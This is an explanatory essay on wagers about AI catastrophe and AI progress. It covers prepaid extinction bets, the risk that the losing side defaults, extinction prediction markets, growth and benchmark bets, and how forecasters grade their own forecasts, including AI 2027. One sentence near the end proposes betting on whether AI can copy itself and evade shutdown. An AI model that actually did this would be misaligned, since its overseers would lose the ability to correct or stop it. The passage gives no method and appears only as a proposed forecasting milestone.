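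The p in the formula covers every way the world could end, not only AI, because the believer keeps the money in all of them. It excludes catastrophes that fall short of the definition, so a believer who puts a 50% chance on AI killing a billion people, but only 10% on extinction, should refuse all three bets at an interest rate of 2%.

### Whether the believer will pay

The sceptic's calculation also has to allow for default. If q is the chance that the believer repays in a world that survives, and i is what the sceptic could earn elsewhere after inflation, he gains on average if

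q(1 − p)R > (1 + i)^T

Grilo keeps his savings in a global share fund and notes that shares returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022. At that rate, €1 would grow to €1.20 over 3.67 years. The bet would turn it into €2 if Colbourn paid in full, so Grilo needs to receive 60% of the repayment (1.20/2) to match the fund. From what he knows of Colbourn, he expects 90%.

He puts the expected gain for his charities at €8,000, which is 90% of €20,000, minus the €10,000 he paid. This leaves out the €2,000 or so that he could have earned in shares, so the gain from betting is closer to €6,000, which is still a good return. By the same standard, Caplan's first bet looks doubtful as an investment, because he would need a 94% chance of repayment to match shares over 13 years.

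One of Caplan's readers objected that he had ignored Yudkowsky's credit risk, which probably depends on how strongly Yudkowsky believes in the danger. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save, and so may be less able to repay. Another reader thought the most important question was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

A believer might also be able to pay but decide not to. One commenter on Grilo's post argued that someone who thinks the world is almost certainly doomed should spend the money on preventing the disaster and worry about their reputation only if everyone survives, so nobody should trust them to repay. The reply was that this attitude of burning the commons for short-term gain had created the danger. Grilo expects the world to look about as risky at the end of 2027 as it did in 2024, which would leave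 Colbourn with no new reason to default. This argument will be weaker if Colbourn has become much more alarmed by then.

Collateral is the usual protection against default. Several people offered to bet against Colbourn, and one, considering a stake of $1,000 to $10,000, wanted it secured on something like a building. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and owned a rental house, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract that used the house as security. An escrow agent (a third party who holds the money until the bet ends) would have to be trustworthy and would tie up his funds. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would have to hold far more than the debt in case prices fell.

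Money held as security is also no use to someone who expects the world to end. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 to get €10,000 for PauseAI, he would have had €10,000 less to spend until 2028 than if he had never bet. If the world then ended, he would never get the €20,000 back. A commenter repeated this argument, which came from Yudkowsky, and told Colbourn to donate the money directly to PauseAI. Colbourn answered that he would get back whatever he had locked up beyond the debt, and that he planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, since he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years.

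His answer explains why the bet might cost him little, but not what he would gain. If the world survived, the €20,000 would go to Grilo. Gwern's comment to Jones suggests a better solution, which is to secure the bet with something the believer can keep using, just as someone with a mortgage can live in the house and spend the borrowed money. But this requires an enforceable claim on the house, and Colbourn couldn't find a way to offer one. Without one, the sceptic must either trust the believer or demand security that makes the bet pointless for the believer.

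### Borrowing from a bank instead

When Caplan announced the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He conceded that it was worthwhile if the purpose was to put two prominent intellectuals' predictions on record. Sumner is right that the payments work like a loan's, but in a prepaid bet both sides have publicly tied them to a disagreement, and the believer may have agreed to an interest rate that would be foolish if she expected to repay. Yudkowsky's rate of 5.5% a year above inflation was fairly ordinary for an unsecured loan, but Colbourn's 21% was unusually high.

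Zach Stein-Perlman raised a stronger objection to Colbourn's bet. He argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later, which is cheaper than €20,000 plus inflation. A bank can't collect after extinction either, so the believer's expected cost of a loan is (1 − p)(1 + r)^T. The bet costs less only if

(1 − p)R < (1 − p)(1 + r)^T

and the 1 − p cancels out. However pessimistic Colbourn is, a cheaper loan beats the bet. The break-even probability compares the bet with doing nothing, which is the right comparison only for a believer who has no better way to borrow.

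Colbourn said that this was his situation. Banks had turned him down for a mortgage because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% over five years, and he could lose his collateral if the lending platform failed. Even at 15%, however, the loan was the better deal on interest alone, because each euro borrowed would have grown to about €1.67 over the length of the bet, compared with €2 plus inflation under Grilo's terms. Grilo replied more generally that a believer should take the cheapest loans until further borrowing becomes as expensive as the bet, and then take the bet as well. That answers Stein-Perlman for someone who has used up her cheap credit. Colbourn apparently had not, since he said he could extend his existing loan.

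Caplan uses the same comparison against believers. He writes that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to borrow massively to enjoy the last few years, and that they obviously would if they took their own views seriously. But people can take the risk seriously without borrowing massively. Someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 20% chance should be very alarmed, but by her own estimate she still has an 80% chance of having to repay her loans. Many believers also want money mainly to prevent the catastrophe, and ruining themselves would make that harder if it came later than they feared. Caplan's argument does count against people who say that doom within a few years is nearly certain but still save for retirement.

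### Bets made for publicity, or as a joke

Colbourn said his main motive was to signal how seriously he took the risk, and that he would consider the publicity a success if it got even one more person to take it as seriously as he did. He had hoped to bet against someone who dismissed the danger entirely, rather than a fellow member of the effective altruism movement. He also thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than €20,000 in 2028.

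These benefits make his acceptance weaker evidence that he thought extinction was likely. If he would have paid €5,000 in 2028 for the same publicity, his break-even probability of extinction falls from 40% to 15%, at an interest rate of 5%. If he valued the publicity at €8,100 or more, he should have accepted even if he thought extinction was impossible.

One commenter thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief while expecting to lose money on it and gain enough publicity to make up for the loss. As a more extreme example, the commenter cited the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which he later conceded. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He gave himself a 50% chance of never having to repay, and thought his investments would more than double if the world survived. A 50% chance of repaying €20,000 makes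 his average repayment €10,000, the amount Grilo paid, so he comes out ahead at any positive interest rate. His investment profits strengthen the case for the bet only if it let him invest money that he would otherwise have given to PauseAI.

Yudkowsky's reasons for betting were stranger. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, he wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go-playing program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky therefore hoped to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" by getting him to bet that the world would survive. The terms required Caplan to mention this plan when he announced the bet.

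Yudkowsky warned that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but added that when he imagined what he could get from Caplan's winning streak, survival until 2030 seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for. That comment is better evidence of his expectations than the bet, in which he risked a net $100 before inflation. Another reader complained that neither man had staked much relative to his income.

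### What an accepted bet shows

A believer's acceptance of the bet shows at most that her probability is above the break-even point, and only if she had no cheaper loan, intended to repay and gained nothing else from betting. Yudkowsky did not meet all of these conditions, because he was partly joking, and neither did Colbourn, who wanted publicity. Colbourn's statement that he gives humanity about a 50% chance is better evidence of his beliefs than the bet is, although staking €20,000 makes the statement more credible.

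The sceptic's acceptance is even less informative. On Grilo's figures for default and share returns, the bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance of extinction before 2028 below about 34%. Grilo put it at less than one in a million, but someone alarmed enough about AI to put it at 30% should also have accepted.

Offering the believer a range of repayments would reveal more. For a bet of the same length at an interest rate of 5%, she should agree to repay 1.5 times the money if her probability is above 20%, four times if it is above 70%, and ten times if it is above 88%. If she accepts 1.5 and refuses four, her probability likely lies between 20% and 70%. That estimate still depends on having the right interest rate, and a refusal may only mean that she dislikes debt.

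A narrower condition can also help. A commenter on Caplan's post claims to have paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 plus inflation if someone creates a superintelligent AI without aligning its goals with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain on average if he puts the chance of both happening below 1%. This bet tests his main claim, that such an AI would kill everyone, much more directly than a bet on whether humans will still be here in 2030. But the commenter mentions no deadline, and Yudkowsky could keep the $10 because nobody builds such an AI.

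Survival to the end of a short bet is at least some evidence against the believer's estimate. Someone who thinks a believer's 40% estimate and a sceptic's near-zero estimate are equally likely to be right should lower their confidence in the 40% estimate from 50% to 37.5% if the world survives. A quiet decade changes confidence in a one-in-six risk over a century much less, because the believer in the short bet expected the disaster sooner. Bets on economic growth or AI test scores avoid most of the difficulties with loans and collection, since both sides expect to be alive when the bet ends.

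### Why extinction markets don't give probabilities

On a prediction market, a "Yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and a "No" share pays $1 if it does not. The two prices add up to about $1, and people usually read the Yes price as the event's probability, so 3 cents means 3%. Someone who believes humans will go extinct has the same problem here as in an ordinary bet. A Yes share on extinction can never pay her, so however certain she is, it is worthless to her unless she hopes to sell it before then.

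The price might still not fall to zero, because money tied up in a bet could earn interest elsewhere. Polymarket's contracts on whether Jesus Christ will return by the end of a given year show how large this effect can be when hardly any trader seems to expect the event. According to the LessWrong essay *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), the price of Yes on the 2025 contract rose as high as 5% in its first three days and then settled at 3%. Someone could have made more than $13,000 by betting No, but would have had to lock up over $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%, when government bonds paid about 4%.

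Suppose everyone is certain that an event will not happen, and traders can earn i a year elsewhere. A No share that pays $1 after T years is then worth 1/(1 + i)^T today. Nobody has a reason to buy No, and so push down the price of Yes, unless Yes costs more than

1 − 1/(1 + i)^T

With nine months left and an interest rate of 4%, this is 2.9 cents, almost exactly the price at which the 2025 contract settled. *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities* makes the same general argument, that even if all traders agree on a probability, the price must also reflect what their money could earn elsewhere.

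The results for 2025 fit this explanation fairly well. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people bet about $3.3 million on the contract, mostly on No. IBTimes UK's *Jesus Christ's Second Coming* (2026) reports that the 5.5% annual return, before fees, went to those who bought No around Easter. That implies a Yes price of about 3.7 cents at the time. The return was somewhat better than Treasury bills paid, but buyers also risked Polymarket failing or resolving the question wrongly. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* reports that Yes on the 2026 contract stood at 2.1% on 12 June 2026. Anyone who bought No that day and held it to the end of the year would earn about 3.9% a year.

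Interest explains why sceptics leave the price above zero, but not why anyone buys Yes. According to a trader's theory reported in the LessWrong essay, the buyers expect other people to need cash. When there is an exciting election, traders who hold No may sell at a small loss to free their money for better bets, which raises the price of Yes. Yes shares on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, rose from about 0.3 cents in late October 2024 to 1.5 cents on election day, though the essay puts her true chance at 0.1%. Anyone who bought and sold at those prices made five times their money without needing to believe she would win. Some Yes buyers may also be joking, or collecting the rewards that Polymarket pays traders for keeping offers open on both sides.

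The price can also move for reasons unrelated to the event or to interest. In early 2026, Polymarket opened a second contract on whether the price of Yes in the first would be above 5% at a certain hour on 17 February. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* attributes a jump in the odds of Christ's return to bets on this second contract. InGame reports that the price rose from about 2 cents in early January to a peak of 4.7 cents on 10 February, and that traders put more than $665,000 into the second contract. That contract settled at zero. Someone with a large stake in it could have profited by pushing up the price in the first contract, even if they lost money on the first.

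In markets on extinction, interest distorts prices more the longer the contract runs. At 4% interest, sceptics have no reason to correct a Yes price of 11 cents on extinction within three years, or of 95 cents on extinction within 75 years. These limits stay the same even if traders think extinction is quite likely, because money kept in government bonds would be just as useless after extinction as a No share. Believers won't pay anything for Yes, and sceptics won't sell it below the limit, so the price can settle anywhere between zero and the limit, whatever the traders believe.

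One commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that prediction markets should invest traders' stakes in short-term government bonds and pay out the interest with the winnings. In most markets on unlikely events, this would probably bring the price closer to the probability. In a market on extinction, sceptics would then have a reason to push down the price of Yes, but believers would still have no reason to buy it. The price would therefore fall to about zero whatever the risk.

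## Bets on milestones that should come before a catastrophe

A believer and a sceptic can avoid the problem of collecting after doomsday by betting on a milestone that both expect to live to see. Someone who thinks AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone will usually expect it to pass difficult tests or transform the economy first, while someone who thinks AI is overrated will not, so they can bet on either of those. Neither has to pay in advance, so interest rates matter much less than they do for prepaid bets. The drawback is that winning such a bet doesn't show that the winner is right about the catastrophe.

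### The growth bet of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X about whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. Within two days he had agreed terms with the philosopher William MacAskill and three others. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the stakes as high, and they are about 750 times those of the bet between Rees and Pinker. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) divide the money into three bets.

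| Expects fast growth | Stake | Doubts it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$60,000** | | **$240,000** |

The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per head (output per person, adjusted for inflation) is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter at least one year earlier.

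The peak rule excludes recoveries from recessions. Suppose output per head falls from 100 to 88 in a slump and climbs to 102 a year later. It has grown 16% in a year but is only 2% above its old peak, so the fast-growth side does not win.

The threshold is very high. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports on three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, which does not present them as predictions. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the "extreme" scenario, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work without human help. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but GDP that year is only 8.3% higher than without AI, and Moll and Ho would still be ahead. They would win even if output per head grew by 14% every year for seven years, which would make Americans two and a half times as rich.

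Only human beings count in the population. This protects the fast-growth side, because output per head could fall during a boom if statisticians one day counted AI systems as people. But the terms do not require AI to have caused the growth, so that side could also win because of a disaster. If a pandemic killed 20% of Americans and output fell by only 5%, output per head would rise by 19%.

The figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which revises its estimates. If a release puts growth above the peak at between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Otherwise, the fast-growth side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, so a first estimate of 15.6% would settle the bet even if the bureau later cut the figure to 14.9%. The other side wins if no quarter has qualified by the first estimate for the end of 2033,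 due in early 2034.

If the result is disputed, or the bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide. The bettors have put off choosing one, which is the weakest part of the terms. They could easily have agreed on a name in August 2026, when nobody knew whom a dispute would favour, but agreeing will be harder if Ho is about to lose $200,000.

Nobody has put money in escrow, and under its terms the bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation". The payments will rise with consumer prices. Winners would receive cash, except MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk.

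### Reading the odds as a limit on belief

A bettor who risks s dollars to win w dollars gains on average if the probability of winning is above

s / (s + w)

For the fast-growth side, this is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. In the terms, 20% is the "implied probability" of fast growth, but neither side has to believe that figure. Their acceptance of the bet suggests that MacAskill puts the chance above 20% and Moll puts it below, but it doesn't show by how much. Their estimates could be two percentage points apart or nearly a hundred.

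Even those limits assume that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. Explosive growth may make everyone much richer, so that an extra dollar matters less. If it matters half as much to both sides, the fast-growth side risks $1 to win the equivalent of $2, and the break-even probability rises to a third. A believer who gives fast growth a 30% chance should then turn the bet down, while a sceptic who agrees with that 30% should accept it. A believer who expects a boom to end in catastrophe has another reason to refuse, because she may have little time to spend her winnings.

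Bettors can avoid most of this guesswork by publishing their own probabilities beside the odds. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor gives himself roughly a one-in-four chance of winning, and the other gives him about 4%. The second bettor says that if he lost, it would most likely be because of something like a fraud at one of the companies named in the terms, so a loss might not change his mind about AI.

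### Feast or famine

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but does not know whether for better or worse. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon. Under their bet, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real world output in at least one year by the end of 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Both amounts will rise with inflation.

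Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so his break-even probability is 1/6, or about 17%. Output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, it would not double in that time. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier 20-year period.

Caplan judges his bet with Karnofsky, and must decide what output "conceptually" was, whatever the official figures say. He has promised to count production that statisticians might miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. Moll and MacAskill rely entirely on an official series, which would leave such factories out. Their method leaves less room for argument, but Caplan and Karnofsky's is closer to what Caplan and Karnofsky disagree about.

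Caplan acknowledges that he is judging his own bet. The word "plausible" helps Karnofsky, who does not have to show that output probably quadrupled, but Caplan also decides what is plausible. He has named three backup adjudicators, who would declare a winner only if one of the bettors died or became incapacitated, and in that case nobody would pay.

A boom and a collapse both count as wins for Karnofsky, so someone who gives either one an 18% chance should take his side, even if they give the other no chance. If he wins because output quadruples and everyone prospers, nobody's warning has come true. A collapse wouldn't necessarily confirm a warning about AI either, since the terms would also count one that followed a nuclear war in which AI played no part. Karnofsky wanted to capture the idea that things will get "extremely crazy", and the bet does that well, but whether he was right about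 danger would depend on why he won.

### Seven milestones and two early concessions

In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave a greater than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities in three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), replied that this was strongly overstated. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at 3:1.

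Two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's bets. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 deadline. To break even on average, Helm-Burger needed at least a 75% chance that two milestones would be reached in time. Barnett said at the start that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and he took it because he thought he would gain on average.

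One commenter objected that the offer did not contradict the warning, since someone could consistently give dangerous AI a 30% chance, give two milestones by 2030 a 60% chance, and refuse the bet. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of human-level AI, so anyone who gave such AI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. That is true, but the higher chance need not reach 75%. The even-odds version was a better challenge, though someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2029 could still think 2026 too early for two milestones.

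By November 2022, Barnett thought he would probably lose, and he had reviewed his list item by item.

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Guessing earns 25%, so 80% does not show great competence |
| One training run that uses over 10^30 calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily get there |
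| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition-level coding problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Programs could pass the tests without being correct |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano, whose criteria the bet used, may have exaggerated the difficulty |
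| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive well over that distance in their lives |

Barnett's main error was trusting what others had written about the tests. MATH's creators had described it as difficult, and the best earlier score was 6.9%. When a new model did far better in mid-2022, he downloaded the problems and found many that an online calculator could solve. He also learned that the 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. He wrote that he was "quite shocked" not to have noticed his poor reasoning on almost every item.

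The bet's structure also worked against him, because he would lose if any two of the seven milestones were met. If each had an independent 25% chance, the chance of at least two would be about 56%. A sceptic can therefore doubt each milestone and still be more likely to lose than win. The exact figure would differ because progress in AI tends to raise all the scores together.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu on 23 December. GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% on each of the 57 subjects, so Barnett did not think he had lost yet. He preferred to pay at once because even a win would probably have come from a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but offered to return it if the milestones unexpectedly were not met.

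A concession is much more trustworthy than a claim of victory like Alexander's in 2022, because the person conceding loses money. It also shows that he has changed his mind, years before the outcome is known. But a concession is still a forecast, so anyone scoring the bet should record it separately from the eventual outcome. Since only the side expecting progress can win before the deadline, a tally of bets settled so far will overstate that side's success.

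By 2025, people looking back at the list judged that AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics items, while the dishwashing robot and Tesla's cars had not met theirs. The physical tasks are probably harder for AI, but they also require more reporting. A robot's makers must publish its speed and malfunction rate, and Tesla must report the mistakes that human drivers prevented. A machine could therefore do the task before the data needed to confirm it were available.

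Losing a bet against fast progress on tests does not show that dangerous AI is near, though one reader argued that Barnett should now accept the original warning because the bet had failed to disprove it. Barnett did move his estimates earlier over about two years. His median date for AI that would do very well on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that would radically transform human life moved from about 2070 to 2047.

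Barnett has since taken the other side in a bet about growth. According to Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak in some year before 2043. Caplan, who expects to lose an earlier AI bet to Barnett, was also ready to bet against him on growth.

### Olympiad gold

The safety researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on the same olympiad, with no money at stake. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI less than an 8% chance of earning a gold medal in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky would receive one "bit" of credit if AI won a gold medal, and Christiano would receive an eighth of a bit if it did not.

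These amounts are the differences between their log scores, using logarithms to base 2:

- if AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- if it does not: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question later resolved Yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

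Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had also thought gold unlikely. His squared error was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50%. The winner of a bet may only have been less wrong than the loser.

Christiano had warned that an IMO gold medal would be a noisy test, because AI might get an easy set of problems in one of its four attempts. He put the chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years at less than 4%. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests that his concern was justified. In 2025, both models solved five problems that were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and failed the sixth, which was exceptionally hard. Epoch thought the result showed better reliability rather than new abilities.

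Christiano also wrote down in advance how the result would change his forecasts. An AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years and never solved the hardest problems. This practice is worth copying because it stops a loser from deciding afterwards that the bet was never important. By the time of the result, one reader had lost track of what the two men fundamentally disagreed about.

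### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a broader bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

Four of the tasks are things many adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require expert skill: writing sound legal briefs and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The four hardest include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help. An AI that managed the other six would still need to do two of these. The bettors left out robotics, partly so that hardware would not decide the result.

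Brundage risks $20,000 to gain $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, while Marcus needs only 9%. The terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so they are betting over who chooses the charities.

The bet is still open. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below the 91% he needs to break even on average. That forecast is too old to show who is ahead now. The outcome will also depend heavily on a panel of judges with broad discretion, who must decide what counts as a Pulitzer-quality book.

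### Capability and danger

Suppose two sceptics, Ana and Ben, are asked about an AI milestone and a catastrophe. Both think the catastrophe can't happen unless AI reaches the milestone first.

| | Chance of milestone | Catastrophe if AI reaches it | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Ben | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |

If AI reaches the milestone, Ana's probability of catastrophe should jump from 5% to 50%, because her low estimate depended on AI not getting far. Ben's should rise only from 0.8% to 1%, because he expects people to control powerful AI. Ana would have lost a bet on the milestone, and Ben would have won it.

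Alexander brings up this kind of loss in Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

He argues that Pinker has doubted, at each new generation of GPT models since 2019, that AI could become more intelligent. Pinker's arguments against the danger include the claim that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Failed predictions about AI's limits count against that claim, but they would count much less against someone who, like Ben, expects AI to be both powerful and safe.

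Someone can doubt AI's progress and still worry about its risks. Marcus worries about AI advancing rapidly without similar progress on giving it human values, and Brundage, who expects fast progress, wants "brakes" on it. If Marcus wins their bet, AI will have been less capable than Brundage expected, but both may be just as worried about what comes next.

Someone who warns of a catastrophe can also lose a milestone bet and still be right about the danger. Barnett found it baffling that human-level AI could be imminent while robots could not wash dishes. Commenters replied that an AI could do enormous harm through software alone, in which case the limits of robots would not be reassuring. The original warning's author expected only the MMLU and APPS milestones to be met in the future they had imagined.

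Growth is an even less reliable sign for someone who expects the world to end suddenly. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky considers a four-year doubling of the world economy less likely than Christiano does, because he expects the world to end first. Christiano offered to bet that there was more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before then unless the world was about to end. Moll would therefore win his bet if growth stayed slow until 2033, but that would not refute Yudkowsky.

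GDP may not track technology well. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that although richer countries and later decades are usually more prosperous, the future with the fastest GDP growth is not necessarily the one with the most prosperity or the most advanced technology. AI could transform life, or become dangerous, without producing a 15% jump in GDP.

### Terms that would bear on a catastrophe

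The milestone should be a step toward the feared disaster. A finding that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown is closer to a loss of control than any GDP figure, though it is harder to judge. Bettors should also bet on good and bad outcomes separately. Karnofsky and Caplan could have made one bet on output quadrupling and another on its halving, each with its own odds. Readers could then have inferred a bound on the probability Karnofsky gave each outcome.

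Before the result is known, each bettor should publish three probabilities: that AI will reach the milestone, that a catastrophe will happen if it does, and that a catastrophe will happen if it does not. These would show whether a sceptic resembles Ana or Ben, and how much each side should change its mind after the result. If neither side's probability of catastrophe depends on the result, the bet is only about technology.

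A conditional bet could test the danger more directly. Moll and MacAskill might agree to bet, if growth passes 15%, on whether an AI-caused disaster kills at least a million people in the following five years. If growth never reaches 15%, the bet is void. At 4:1 odds, the person who fears a disaster would need to think it more than 20% likely once AI has transformed the economy. The growth bet doesn't test that belief. A disaster of that size would leave nearly everyone alive, so the winner could probably still collect.

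## Researchers who grade their own published forecasts

Forecasters can mark their old forecasts right or wrong even if they can't find anyone to bet against. Barnett reviewed his seven milestones this way before conceding his bet, but the bet had already determined which predictions he would grade. Most forecasters scatter their predictions through essays, talks and posts, so they have to choose which ones to grade, and that choice can change the result as much as the grading does.

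Suppose an analyst has made 40 predictions, of which 20 came true. She reviews them from memory, recalling 80% of her successes but only 40% of her failures. She will find 16 successes and eight failures, and sincerely report a record of 67% instead of 50%. To guard against this, and against generous marking, she should:

1. List every claim that has come due before looking up how any of them turned out.
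2. Adopt a rule for vague claims, such as leaving them out but reporting how many there were.
3. Ask an outsider to assign the grades, or at least to check a sample.
4. Choose a simple baseline to beat, such as "the trend continues" or "nothing much changes this year".
5. Publish every grade, including the misses.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does well at grading its forecasts completely and publishing the misses. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which are graded in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, the team counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. But the team grades its own work, and the hit rate doesn't show whether the predictions were bold or easy.

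### AI 2027 after its first year

In April 2025, a group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but would have offered fewer specific claims to examine. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, but by publication the authors' medians were somewhat later.

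In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's claims about 2025 with what had happened. They graded 15 numerical predictions and published them all in a spreadsheet. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
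| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Two different published trajectories | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Faster growth | Behind pace |
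| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

For each prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. In the simplest case, if a milestone comes six months after publication in the story but nine months after in reality, the pace is 6/9, or about 0.67.

Lifland and Kokotajlo reported a headline result of about 65%. They averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they thought this was too much weight for a topic that was not their main source of uncertainty. Their reason is sensible, and the figure they chose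 makes their story look worse.

The choice of weighting matters because the authors used the pace to move the story's dates. In the story, the takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. With the 84% figure it would start around May 2027, and with 58% around April 2028. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

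Two of the grades show that it can be hard to tell what the original prediction was. The graph of coding tasks that the group shared in 2025 contained an error. Progress was slower than the line on that graph but slightly faster than a central trajectory from the group's model. The group was right to report both results, but the score should be based on the published line, because otherwise forecasters could replace a failed prediction with the one they meant to make.

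The research speed-up raises a different problem, because the estimate of its starting point changed. After the story came out, the testing group METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Lifland and Kokotajlo then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Suppose they had first thought that AI made research 1.3 times as fast, and had predicted 1.5 by the end of the year. If they later decided that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3, the speed-up grew by 0.2, as they had predicted, but measured against the original 1.3 it did not grow at all.

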